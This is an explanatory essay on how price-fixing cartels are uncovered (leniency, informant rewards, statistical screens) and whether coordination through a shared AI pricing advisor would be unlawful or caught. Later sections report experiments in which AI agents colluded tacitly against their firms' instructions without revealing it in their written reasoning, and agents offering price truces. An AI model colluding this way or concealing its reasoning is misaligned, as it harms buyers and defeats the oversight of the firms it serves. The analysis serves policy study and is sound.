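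The conspiracy that Topkins admitted ended in or about the same month. Art.com may have discovered the price-fixing during its own inquiries, and it would then have had a strong reason to report it before anyone else did. But none of these documents shows that Art.com did so, or that the three men's whistleblowing had anything to do with prices. The source could equally have been one of the other poster sellers. The Justice Department normally doesn't disclose which companies have confessed, so the source may never become public.

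It is clearer how prosecutors could use one participant to reach others. Topkins's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice required him to hand over documents, give interviews and testify if asked. In return, prosecutors promised not to use what he told them to increase the sales figure used to calculate his sentence, and not to charge him again over the poster conspiracy. The grand jury charged Trod and Aston four months after the Department announced his plea, and the Department made those charges public only after the searches in England.

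### One agency out of thirty

The E-TURAS cap came to light much faster, after about seven months. The Lithuanian Competition Council cited 700LT, the agency that reported it, as an example of how a cartel member can avoid a fine. Neither the Council nor the judgment on EU Law Radar gives 700LT's motive, though immunity is an obvious possibility.

An agency that reported the cap could offer unusually good evidence, because the administrator's message set out the whole plan and other agencies had copies in their mailboxes. Customers could see only a 3 percent discount on several websites, which could have come from agencies copying each other.

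Other agencies also knew about the cap. The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania found those that opposed it not liable, but an objection sent to Eturas did not alert the Competition Council. The agencies that knew and did not object had the most to gain from confessing, and only one participant, 700LT, received immunity.

### Outsiders who read the marketing

RealPage marketed its software openly, telling landlords that it would increase their revenue. In 2021 one of its executives told an industry audience that he thought the software was driving up rents, and ProPublica quoted him in its 2022 article. Dozens of tenants sued after that first story, according to ProPublica's later report on the company's settlement with the government.

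The Justice Department had already had a chance to examine RealPage's business in 2017, when it reviewed and allowed the company's purchase of LRO, a competing rent-setting product. In a merger review, officials mainly consider whether the purchase would reduce competition between the two companies and others that sell the same thing. They may not consider how the product affects competition among the customers who use it.

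Other evidence stayed private until the government investigated. Prosecutors later said that one landlord had told RealPage it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within 11 months. Neither the landlord nor RealPage had any reason to tell the tenants. The renters' settlements go back only to October 2018, four years before the first suits. That is the usual time limit for federal antitrust damages, so the conduct could have started earlier.

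Lawyers for hotel guests filed the Las Vegas suit in January 2023 and the Atlantic City suit that May, within months of ProPublica's article. The guests relied on Cendyn's own statements, such as its 90 percent acceptance figure. In Atlantic City they also used each casino hotel's occupancy and average room rate, which New Jersey's casino regulator publishes but which are hard to get in most hotel markets.

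| Case | Who brought it to light | Likely reason | How long it had lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posters, United States | Not public | Not public | About five months, as charged |
| Posters, Britain | GB eye, a participant | Immunity | More than four years |
| E-TURAS | 700LT, a participant | Immunity | About seven months |
| RealPage | ProPublica | News reporting | At least four years, according to the renters |
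| Las Vegas hotels | Guests and their lawyers | Damages and legal fees | About eight years after all the hotels had the software |

The participants who confessed could describe the coordination firsthand, and GB eye gave the CMA e-mails proving there had been an agreement. ProPublica and the hotel guests could show that competitors used the same product and that its seller promised higher prices, but not what the competitors had understood about one another. The Las Vegas guests lost their case without getting that evidence.

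Outsiders probably found the shared-software cases because companies advertise their pricing software widely to customers such as hotels, whereas poster sellers who have agreed on a price have reason to hide it. Software companies may disclose less about their products now that plaintiffs quote their brochures in court.

### Leniency

Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess receives immunity. The programme that European authorities adopted in 2006, quoted by the American Society of International Law, grants immunity to a firm that reports its own participation "if it is the first to submit evidence". The United States has had a leniency policy since 1978 and in 1993 made immunity automatic for a company that qualifies before an investigation begins.

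Being the first company to confess matters a great deal. The CMA imposed no fine on GB eye, which did so, but reduced Trod's fine by only 20 percent for its later admission.

Leniency works by making cartel members afraid that another member will confess first. In the two-seller example, colluding brings each seller an extra 225 a week, or 11,700 a year. Suppose each seller faces a fine of 200,000 if the cartel is exposed, but the first to confess pays nothing. A seller that looks one year ahead does better by confessing if it thinks the chance of its rival confessing that year is above about 6 percent (11,700 / 200,000). Without leniency, confessing would bring a certain fine of 200,000, so the seller would keep quiet even if it trusted its rival much less.

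Immunity in one jurisdiction does not protect a firm in another. According to ASIL, the Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that the leniency programmes of the EU and its member states operate independently of each other. A firm that has sold in several countries may therefore have to apply to several authorities at once, and a rival can still apply to one of them first.

Authorities do not always act quickly after a company confesses. In a later British case about Leicester City-branded clothing, the retailer JD Sports approached the CMA in January 2021. The CMA opened its investigation that September and granted immunity in June 2023. In the earlier case, GB eye had waited about two months for an investigation and a year for its immunity agreement.

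The economist Nathan Miller estimated the effect of the 1993 American policy in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using 20 years of federal cartel cases. His model implies that the policy raised the rate at which authorities detected cartels by 62 percent and cut the rate at which new ones formed by 59 percent. Both figures depend on the model because nobody can observe either rate directly. The number of cartels discovered, which is easier to check, rose when the policy began and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if authorities first caught more of the existing cartels and then had fewer left to find.

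Leniency misses some coordination because a company confesses when it believes it has broken the law and fears that someone else will report it first. A landlord that thinks it has bought ordinary forecasting software has nothing to confess, and neither do firms that have settled into tacit collusion. Leniency is also of little use if only one person or company knows how the coordination works.

### Paying people who report

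An employee may want to report a cartel when the company does not. Leniency can at most protect that employee from prosecution. In July 2025 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the US Postal Service started a programme that pays whistleblowers. A person who voluntarily provides original information can receive 15 to 30 percent of the criminal fine if the fine is at least $1 million. The offence must also affect the Postal Service, its revenue or its property, because the programme relies on the Postal Service's power to pay rewards.

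In January 2026 the Department announced the first award, of about $1 million. It followed a $3.28 million criminal penalty for EBlock, an online auction company for used cars, so the whistleblower received roughly the maximum share. The award shows that the Department will pay, but it is weaker evidence on whether the money brings in new cases, because EBlock's case ended less than seven months after the programme began and investigators may already have been working on it.

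The programme would have paid nothing in the American software cases. Topkins's $20,000 fine was far below the minimum for a reward. The government's suits against RealPage and the landlords were civil, so there was no criminal fine to share. An employee who reports pooled rent data today could receive a reward only if prosecutors brought a criminal case.

Britain's CMA pays informants up to £250,000 and does not tie the reward to a fine in the same way. Informants must also weigh the risk of losing their job and struggling to find another in the same trade. Since 2020, US federal law has barred employers from retaliating against staff who report criminal antitrust offences, but it does not require competitors to hire them.

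### Complaints from customers

Anyone can complain to a competition authority. Large buyers are the most useful complainants, because they ask several sellers for quotes, keep records and notice when a supplier stops competing for their business. A person who buys one poster or rents one apartment sees too few prices to notice coordination.

Even a buyer who correctly suspects coordination usually cannot show how it happened. Renters knew well before October 2022 that their rents were rising, but they sued only after ProPublica gave them an explanation they could use in a lawsuit. Authorities also receive complaints about high prices whenever costs or demand rise, so they have to pick out the few that involve coordination.

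### Screens, and one that looks for steady prices

A screen is a statistical test that flags markets whose prices look coordinated. It does not depend on an informant, whom a cartel could bribe or threaten into silence.

Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues developed one of the best-known screens in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006). They studied the prices the US military paid for frozen perch before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. After the collapse, the average price fell by 16 percent, while the standard deviation, a measure of how widely prices vary around their average, rose by more than 200 percent. Because prices had been unusually steady during the conspiracy, the researchers proposed looking for other places where prices barely move.

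The screen divides the standard deviation of a market's prices by their average and compares the result with similar markets. For example, a market with weekly prices of 38, 41, 40, 43 and 38 has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of about 1.9, so its ratio is 4.7 percent. The screen would flag a second market with prices of 55, 55, 54, 55 and 56, because its ratio is only about 1.1 percent.

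The two-seller example shows one reason a cartel's prices stay the same when costs change. If the cost of each unit rises from 10 to 12, competing sellers raise their price from 40 to about 41.33. Colluding sellers would earn the most by raising theirs from 55 to 56, but each would then earn only 1 more a week (1,936 instead of 1,935). That gain is hardly worth reopening the agreement, which could lead to an argument or another incriminating e-mail.

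Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the screen to 1996–2002 prices at petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, and found no groups of neighbouring stations with unusually steady prices. The stations may have been competing, or coordinating while letting their prices vary.

*Screening for Bid Rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2018) applied a related test to bids for road construction in Switzerland, without prior knowledge of whether any firms had colluded. One screen measured the spread of the bids for each contract. When firms have already chosen the winner, the others may submit slightly higher bids for show, and these tend to lie close together. The screens identified a group of suspicious firms, leading the Swiss competition authority to open an investigation and penalise them in 2016.

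Steady prices can have innocent causes, such as long supply contracts, stable costs or the expense of printing new menus. A cartel's prices can also change constantly. Trod and GB eye still adjusted their prices to compete with cheaper third sellers, so a screen for low price variance could easily have missed them.

### Why most flagged markets may be innocent

A screen can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 markets, of which 200 are coordinated. If the screen catches 70 percent of the coordinated markets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it will flag 140 coordinated markets and 490 uncoordinated ones.

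| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Not coordinated | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Only 140 of the 630 flagged markets, or 22 percent, are coordinated, and another 60 coordinated markets are not flagged. Innocent markets are so much more common than coordinated ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. An authority that can investigate 20 markets a year would need more than 31 years to investigate all those flagged.

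The list is still useful because a flagged market is 11 times as likely to be coordinated as one picked at random, which has a 2 percent chance. An authority can also start with markets where coordination is more common. If 500 of the 10,000 markets were coordinated, 350 of the 825 flagged markets would be, or 42 percent.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. An equally accurate and fully independent test, run on the 630 flagged markets, would flag about 98 coordinated markets and 25 others. Real tests often use the same prices, though, so both might wrongly flag a market with unusually steady costs.

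Some of the 140 correct alarms might not lead to a case either, because a screen cannot tell a cartel from lawful tacit collusion.

### The yearly chance of being caught

Two studies estimate a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used 184 American cases from 1961 to 1988 and put the chance at 13 to 17 percent at most. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, used cases the European Commission had decided since 1969 and estimated about 13 percent. If the chance is 13 percent a year, half of all cartels would last five years without being caught, and if it is 17 percent, 39 percent would.

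Both studies rely on how long the caught cartels had lasted and how often new cases appeared. If authorities catch cartels quickly, the ones they catch will not have lasted long. But cartels also end for other reasons, such as when members cheat, a new competitor arrives or a manager retires. Those that end unnoticed never enter the data.

Two invented countries show how much this matters. In the first, 10 cartels form each year, none breaks up on its own, and the authority catches 15 percent of existing cartels each year. In the second, 50 form each year. The authority catches 3 percent of existing cartels each year, and another 12 percent break up unnoticed.

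| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| New cartels each year | 10 | 50 |
| Existing cartels at any time | about 67 | about 333 |
| Caught each year | 10 | 10 |
| Average age of a cartel when caught | 6.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Share ever caught | 100% | 20% |

In both countries, 15 percent of cartels end each year from all causes, so the caught ones have the same average age. An economist who had only the records of caught cartels would estimate that 15 percent are caught each year in both countries, which is right for the first but five times too high for the second. For this reason, Bryant and Eckard wrote "at most", and Combe and colleagues also treat their estimate as an upper limit. Cartels that nobody could ever detect would be missing from the data, however many there were.

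Peter Ormosi tried to get around the problem with a method biologists use to count wild animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. If few do, the population must be large. In *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2014), Ormosi treated firms that the authorities had caught colluding as the marked animals and looked at how often they were caught again. He estimated that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms in cartels. His method still has to make assumptions about firms that have never been caught, which may be better at hiding.

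## Would coordination through one AI advisor be unlawful?

Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example consult the same AI advisor, and it recommends a price of 55 to each. If both follow the advice, buyers pay what a cartel would charge. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on which data the advisor used, what the sellers knew, and what each expected the other to do, none of which can be inferred from the price.

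The OECD (2025) reported that there had been no competition cases specifically about AI. As of early November 2026, there was no known ruling on a shared AI advisor. The conclusions below are therefore inferred from cases about hotels, landlords, travel agencies and other businesses. The New York, Connecticut and New Jersey statutes matter only if the two sellers are landlords.

### Advice based on public data and the client's own records

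Each seller uploads its own costs and sales, and the advisor looks up the rival's public price. Neither seller knows that the other uses the same advisor. The advisor recommends a price of 55 to both because its model's training makes it tend to avoid price wars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report, points out that AI systems' decisions can align through a common cause like this as well as through communication.

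Coordination through one AI advisor is almost certainly lawful parallel conduct under US federal law. The Ninth Circuit held that separate software licences did not restrain competition between the Las Vegas hotels, and the Third Circuit distinguished the Atlantic City hotels' alleged conduct from the use of identical formulas.

A plaintiff might argue that a seller who moved to 55 while its rival still charged 40 gave up 450 a week, which makes sense only if it expected the rival to follow. But the seller would have the innocent explanation that it trusted the advice. Reliance on an AI advisor could therefore weaken one of the usual plus factors, though no court has considered this. The explanation would be less convincing if the seller kept losing money for months.

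The result is probably the same in the EU, where firms may adapt to their competitors' existing or expected conduct if each decides independently. But using public data is not always safe. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) describes a case in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies an equivalent rule. Three grocery groups exchanged information that their "price hunters" collected several times a day. The groups argued that anyone could see these prices. The Norwegian authority replied that a chain had little reason to cut a price if its rivals would match the cut within hours. It fined the groups 4.9 billion kroner, and an appeals tribunal upheld the decision. Unlike the two sellers, though, the grocery groups had exchanged information with one another.

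California's statute adds no liability here unless there is a conspiracy or coercion. New York's statute could apply to landlords because it covers public data, but the injunction RealPage won limits its enforcement.

### Both clients' private data at runtime

Suppose the advisor can search both sellers' uploaded files. When one seller asks what price to charge, the advisor checks the other's stock and planned discounts before it answers.

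In the United States, the answer depends largely on the terms the sellers accepted. If those terms allow the provider to use one client's files to advise another, each seller has arguably agreed to share its data, as the Justice Department alleged of RealPage's landlords. The department based its settlement of the RealPage case partly on the principle that firms should not use insight from competitors' sensitive private data to set prices. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, which the OECD describes as the general American standard for information sharing without a price-fixing agreement. The sellers could well lose, because harm is easier to show in a market with only two sellers. But the question is unsettled, because the government's case against RealPage ended without a trial. If the provider had promised to keep the files separate and broke its promise, the sellers would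 not have agreed to share their data.

European law is stricter about the exchange of information itself. Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks for exchanging confidential information about their lending volumes and credit spreads, a component of the interest rates they charged, without accusing them of fixing prices. In 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that such an exchange can restrict competition by object if it can remove uncertainty about competitors' future conduct. An exchange that revealed a rival's planned discount would fit that description well.

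It is less clear whether sharing past sales data is unlawful. Spain's competition authority found that cigarette makers had exchanged daily sales data through a wholesaler, but a Spanish court rejected the case because the authority had not shown that the exchange harmed competition. The judges also doubted that the data were strategically important.

A client that avoids asking how the advisor works may still be liable. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the CMA, Britain's competition authority, told businesses that they may be breaking the law if they can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told them that it does. This is the CMA's own reading of British law, which is similar to EU law on this point. A current investigation may test that reading. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, the CMA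 announced on 2 March 2026 that it was investigating CoStar and the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott over whether the chains had shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by CoStar.

Connecticut's statute and, from July 2027, New Jersey's would probably forbid landlords from using the advisor in this way. New York's would apply only if the landlord acted knowingly or recklessly.

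### Private data used only in training

Suppose instead that the provider trains its next model on clients' conversations, but the finished model cannot open anyone's files. One seller's secrets may have had only a tiny influence on the model, because it was also trained on millions of other conversations. The model may have learned only how customers tend to respond to higher prices, or it may have memorised the seller's plan to charge 55 in the spring and could repeat it to the rival.

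Learning general lessons from old data is probably lawful under both US federal and EU law. Repeating a current plan looks much more like passing on a secret, but a client that had no reason to expect this would still be hard to hold responsible. No court has ruled on either situation.

The closest American guide is RealPage's settlement, which lets the company train on other owners' data after 12 months if the leases have ended. An AI provider cannot safely rely on that period, because the Justice Department said the terms came from an "industry- and fact-specific analysis". Twelve months is the most common length of an apartment lease, but a poster seller's prices may be out of date within a day, and a plan to build a factory could still be a valuable secret after two years.

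Authorities have generally moved away from fixed periods for deciding when data is old enough not to raise concern. In 2023 the Justice Department withdrew guidance for the health sector that had treated data at least three months old as unlikely to cause concern. The European Commission once presumed in its guidelines that individual data became historic after a year. Under the guidelines it adopted in 2023, this depends instead on factors such as how often firms in the market negotiate and how long their contracts last.

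New Jersey's ban on training with other owners' private data applies no matter how old the data are, so the same training could be unlawful for an advisor used by landlords but lawful for one used by poster sellers.

### Sellers who expect the advisor to prevent undercutting

Now each seller knows that the other uses the advisor. Each charges 55 because it expects the advisor to keep the other at 55.

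In the United States, coordination through one AI advisor would probably be an agreement that is illegal per se. The Ninth Circuit said that knowing a rival uses the same product is not enough. But the Third Circuit found an agreement plausible where hotels allegedly understood that they were all committed to the recommended rates and would not undercut one another. The court added in a footnote that whether the software was a hub, an intermediary or a conduit made no difference if it helped competitors carry out an agreement.

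According to Ecer and Ekmekci's *Between Efficiency and Illegality*, the Justice Department opposed a proposed settlement over Google Books in February 2010, long before the RealPage case, partly because the parties would have jointly handed pricing decisions to a shared algorithm.

The legal principle is well established, but the facts would be hard to prove. A plaintiff would need evidence that the sellers relied on a shared plan. With only two sellers, lawful tacit collusion could also keep both prices at 55, so the sellers' prompts could be better evidence than their prices. The prompts might show, for example, that one seller chose the advisor because the other had, or asked it to make sure the rival would also raise its price.

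A European authority would not need to prove a shared commitment. The OECD's 2025 paper says that coordination through a common supplier can be a concerted practice if competitors know, or should know, that a shared algorithm aligns their behaviour. An authority should be careful about claiming that competitors should have known. In Eturas, as reported on EU Law Radar, the Court refused to infer that travel agencies ought to have known about a discount cap merely because Eturas had sent them a message. Japan's competition authority takes a similar approach to the OECD's but looks for a common understanding that the algorithm will coordinate prices, which firms can reach without communicating directly.

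Keeping the sellers' data separate might not protect them from liability. The OECD reports that either a shared pool of data or a shared pricing method can support a hub-and-spoke case if the firms know, or should know, that they are relying on a common solution that reduces competition.

California's ban on using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy would also apply, and the state's new pleading rule would make it easier to bring the case.

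### When neither seller knows

The hardest case arises when the advisor coordinates the sellers on its own initiative. Suppose both sellers let it set their prices directly. Neither knows that the other is a client, and both instruct it only to maximise long-term profit. The advisor can see from its clients' files that they compete, and it sets both prices at 55. The provider neither intended this nor knows about it.

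In the United States, coordination through one AI advisor would probably not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act if neither seller knows the other is involved, because they cannot then have made a commitment to each other. A criminal case would be even harder to make, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that criminal antitrust offences require intent.

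*Operational Agency* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic cartel" for the puzzle of how to hold someone liable when an AI system, rather than a person, appears to have designed the price-fixing. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) adds that it may be impossible to attribute intent to such a system in the traditional sense, or to tell whether several systems are colluding tacitly or explicitly. A single advisor raises a further difficulty because a meeting of minds requires at least two minds, and an advisor that chooses both competitors' prices does not have to persuade anyone or promise anything.

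The best argument for finding an agreement is that a company can make commitments its managers know nothing about. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the Sherman Act for an employee's acts that violated its instructions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If one seller's AI agent offered a price truce at 55 and the other's accepted, as happened in the vending simulations, a court might combine these rules and find that the companies had agreed.

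This argument has two weaknesses: a rule about when contracts bind the parties does not establish that they consciously restrained trade, and software is not an employee. The argument also works better for two agents that exchange promises than for one advisor that sets both prices. Still, the outcome seems contrary to the purpose of antitrust law, which the Third Circuit described as preserving "independent centers of decision-making", because one advisor setting both prices leaves only one such centre.

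EU law leads to a similar result for different reasons. The European Commission's guidelines make a firm responsible for its pricing algorithm. The UK's CMA takes the same approach to consumer law in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. But making a firm responsible for its software does not settle whether it coordinated with other firms. Misleading a customer is unlawful without any coordination, whereas an algorithm's price amounts to price-fixing only if it results from coordination between firms.

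If the advisor is an independent service, a court would probably apply the VM Remonts test, under which these sellers would be liable only if they could reasonably have foreseen the coordination and accepted the risk. The OECD has recommended a similar approach for algorithms, based on whether a firm could have predicted or prevented the harmful behaviour. Authorities would look at how the firm designed and supervised its system, not only at evidence of intent.

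Foreseeability is likely to become the main point of dispute. Experiments with language models have made it easier to foresee that AI systems can keep prices up, but a seller cannot learn from them whether its own rival uses the same advisor. Such a general warning is probably not enough to establish foreseeability under VM Remonts.

The sellers' position changes if the provider tells them that the advisor has been aligning competitors' prices. A seller who then keeps using it in the same way resembles a travel agency that read the E-TURAS message and did nothing. In Europe, the seller should object clearly to the provider, report the practice or start setting its own prices. In the United States, continuing to use the advisor would not prove an agreement, but it could help a plaintiff show one.

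If the advisor used rivals' private data, a landlord might be liable under Connecticut's or New Jersey's law even without knowing about it.

### Whether the provider could be liable

A provider that knows nothing about the coordination is unlikely to be liable under either US federal or EU law. In the United States, its contract with each seller is an agreement only to supply and pay for software. In the EU, AC-Treuhand was liable because it knowingly helped producers achieve their anticompetitive aims. If the two sellers have not coordinated with each other, there may be no cartel for the provider to help.

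The provider's risk is much greater if it knows that its advisor keeps clients' prices up. Suppose its own tests show that the advisor keeps competing clients' prices at 55, and its sales staff promise new clients an end to price wars. Clients who hear that promise may start relying on each other, and the provider would be in a position similar to Cendyn's alleged role among the hotels. The CMA has warned pricing consultants that they could be held to account for giving rival businesses recommendations based on confidential information from each. According to the OECD, authorities also say that both users and designers of pricing algorithms may be liable if they foresee that the tools will be used to coordinate.

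A general-purpose AI company can argue that it is different from RealPage, which sold pricing software to landlords and knew that many of them competed. An AI company may have clients in every industry and no list of which ones are rivals, although clients often tell the AI what they sell and whom they compete with. Courts have not decided whether a company counts as knowing what is in its logs if no employee has read them.

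The Sherman Act leaves a gap when the provider knows about the coordination but the sellers do not. Under Section 1, the provider cannot conspire alone, and sellers who know nothing about the plan have not joined it.

### What Section 5 of the FTC Act might add

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act might cover some coordination through one AI advisor because it prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that invited a competitor to collude, even without evidence that the competitor accepted. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC also said that Section 5 can reach practices that facilitate tacit coordination.

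Courts have not always accepted such a broad reading. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), the FTC challenged several makers of petrol additives over practices that made it easier to match one another's prices, such as announcing price increases well in advance. The FTC did not claim that the companies had agreed to adopt these practices. The Second Circuit set the FTC's order aside, saying that without an agreement, the FTC needed at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason.

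The two sellers would probably pass that test because they had an ordinary reason to ask for pricing advice. A provider would be less likely to pass if it knew about the coordination and left it in place because clients liked the profits. The FTC's strongest case would therefore be against such a provider. The FTC could order the provider to change the system, but buyers could not use Section 5 to sue for their losses.

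Britain's market investigation power fits the problem better. The CMA says it may be able to use this power to remedy coordination without establishing whether the businesses reached a common understanding, or whether any understanding was tacit or explicit. *AI and Consumer Markets*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that British regulators are considering whether this power, ordinary competition law and newer rules for the largest digital companies could apply to AI agents. The European Commission has no equivalent general power to impose remedies after a market investigation.

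### Territories, capacity and wages

An AI advisor can weaken competition without recommending a price. What the firms knew and expected matters just as much here.

Dividing markets is one of the clearest violations. The Third Circuit lists it with price-fixing as a standard example of conduct that is illegal per se. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court condemned an agreement by two bar-review companies to stay out of each other's territories. Article 101 also expressly covers sharing markets. Two supermarket chains would therefore take a serious risk if each stayed in its home region because it expected the advisor to keep the other chain in its own.

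Competitors may lawfully stay out of one another's territories if each decides to do so independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to enter one another's territories. The Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed because each company had obvious reasons of its own to stay put. An advisor that gives two chains the same cautious advice could also lead each to stay out of the other's territory.

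An agreement to limit capacity can be as harmful as an agreement to fix prices, since limiting supply also raises prices. American courts generally treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal per se, but sharing production data without such an agreement usually falls under the rule of reason.

The Justice Department and several states accused Agri Stats, a data and consulting company, of helping competing meat processors exchange information on prices, output and costs. Under a settlement proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats would stop reporting individual companies' private data and would have to offer most of its information to anyone in the United States, including the processors' customers. An AI advisor that drew on rivals' production plans could raise the same concerns. Manufacturers who independently use the same forecasting software are in a safer position, and the Third Circuit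 distinguished them from the hotels.

Employers compete for workers, so an agreement between them on wages is also price-fixing. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines stating that exchanging pay information through shared software can be unlawful even if employers do not have to follow the software's recommendations. California's statute treats workers' pay as a price. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel in which they agreed not to hire each other's staff, exchanged sensitive information and divided up national markets.

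### Joint lobbying

Competitors in the United States may usually lobby together, even for a law that will hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), which concerned a publicity campaign by railroads for laws against the trucking industry. The two sellers could therefore openly agree to follow an AI advisor's suggestion and ask lawmakers for a licensing rule that would keep out a third seller.

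The protection does not cover a sham, such as a series of baseless lawsuits meant only to burden a competitor, or price-fixing used to put pressure on the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' fees, and the Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful boycott. The two sellers may therefore ask the government to set a legal minimum price of 55, but they may not agree to charge 55 while they wait for its decision.

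The EU has no equally broad doctrine. Asking a government for a new law would usually fall outside Article 101 because the request does not itself restrict competition between the firms. But the firms could still violate Article 101 by exchanging sensitive information while planning the campaign.

The table gives the likely result of each situation. "Lawful" means lawful under the competition rules named in the column.

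| Situation | US federal law | EU law | New state laws | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data and the client's own | Lawful | Lawful | New York's may cover landlords | Fairly well |
| Both clients' private data at runtime | Possibly unlawful under the rule of reason | Probably unlawful if the client could expect it | Connecticut's and New Jersey's probably cover landlords | Clearer in the EU than in the US |
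| Private data in training only | Probably lawful if old and general | Probably lawful if old and general | New Jersey's will cover landlords | No ruling |
| Sellers expect the advisor to prevent undercutting | Probably illegal per se | Probably unlawful | California's covers all sellers | The principle is settled, but proof is difficult |
| Neither seller knows | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Connecticut's and New Jersey's may cover landlords if the advisor uses private data | Untested |
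| Agreed territories, output or wages | Illegal per se | Unlawful | California's covers output and wages | Well settled, except for AI advisors |
| Joint lobbying | Largely protected | Usually lawful | Not aimed at lobbying | Well settled in the US |

### Whether the law should go further

Some researchers want new rules for AI systems that coordinate without an agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents colluded tacitly even when their instructions showed the firm did not want them to. The agents' written reasoning did not always reveal this, and preventing the collusion took considerable effort. The paper argues that tacit collusion of this kind does not meet the standard of proof for a conspiracy, so agents should have to pass a behavioural test before firms use them for market decisions.

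Harrington made a related proposal in 2018. He argued that courts look for communication between managers because they cannot see what the managers are thinking, but that they can test a pricing program. The law could therefore ban programs that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing competitors. Courts that test a program also do not have to rely on an AI system's own explanation of its behaviour.

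However, a certificate might be a poor guide to how a system will behave in a particular firm. A provider could test the model, but each client writes its own instructions. Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by rewriting a few lines of instructions, and Keppo and colleagues found that the number and type of competitors mattered too.

There is also a strong argument against making the sellers liable. A seller that receives a recommendation of 55 cannot see what the advisor told its rival. If following the same advice were an offence, the seller would have to reject advice that might be good, or ask its rival what it had been told, which could itself break the law. In 1962, the legal scholar Donald Turner raised a similar objection to punishing tacit collusion, arguing that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Richard Posner, later a federal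 judge, replied in 1969 that sellers choose to keep prices high and that penalties could change their choice. His reply does not work for sellers who do not know that any coordination is taking place.

Broad liability could also discourage useful services. The OECD reports that authorities have cautioned against extending liability to tools that only help a firm analyse its own position or compare itself with others. Business at OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a submission on behalf of companies, describes information exchange as common and often necessary in business.

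These objections are weaker against providers. A provider can ask its system the same question on behalf of several invented competitors, compare the answers, and change the system if it keeps steering them towards a joint price. A duty to do this would not require any seller to guess what its rival had been told.

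## Would coordination through one AI advisor be caught?

Suppose again that an AI advisor recommends a price of 55 to two sellers who would charge 40 if they competed. The earlier software cases came to light because a participant confessed or because outsiders read what a software company said about its product. Confessions and company statements are less likely to reveal coordination here, but the advisor may leave evidence that the poster sellers and landlords did not.

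### Who could confess

GB eye and the travel agency 700LT reported coordination they knew about. A seller could do the same if it chose the advisor because its rival had, and expected the advisor to stop them from undercutting each other. That seller would also have reason to fear that its rival would confess first.

A firm may also discover later that its pricing tool has been sharing confidential information among rivals. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks*, the CMA has updated its leniency policy to cover the exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. The firm could probably seek leniency even if it had never spoken to a competitor.

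If neither seller knows about the coordination, leniency cannot help, because neither has anything to confess.

The provider's staff would then be the most likely informants. An engineer who tests how the model advises competing firms might notice that it steers them towards the same high price, but few would run that test unless they already suspected a problem. The CMA's reward is for information about illegal cartels, and the American reward depends on a criminal fine, so an engineer who reported coordination that no client knew about would probably receive neither.

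### What buyers and journalists could see

A buyer sees only two shops charging 55. ProPublica could tell renters more because RealPage marketed its software openly.

A company that sells a general-purpose AI system has little reason to advertise that the system can raise clients' prices. Clients also use it to write, program and analyse documents, and a promise to end price wars would attract regulators. A company that builds a hotel pricing assistant on such a system still has to convince hotels that it will raise their revenue, so its brochures could be as revealing as Cendyn's. Journalists are therefore more likely to find coordination through a specialised product than through managers' conversations with a chatbot.

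Journalists can, however, test a public AI system themselves by describing two invented competitors in separate conversations and checking whether the answers in both warn against a price war. Such a test would show a tendency in the model, as Fish and colleagues' experiments did, but not what any real firm asked or how it used the answer.

### Decisions that leave no price series

If the two sellers follow the advisor's prices every week, a screen has as much data as in any other market and produces the same false alarms. Strategic advice produces much less data. A firm decides only once whether to close a factory, and two supermarket chains that stay out of each other's regions produce no event to record.

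If two chains each open one shop in one of two towns, chosen at random, they will pick different towns half the time, so an investigator learns little from seeing it happen. If each picks five of ten towns at random, they will avoid each other completely only once in 252 times, so a complete split would look suspicious. But real chains don't choose at random. If one has its warehouse in the north and the other in the south, each has a good reason to stay near home.

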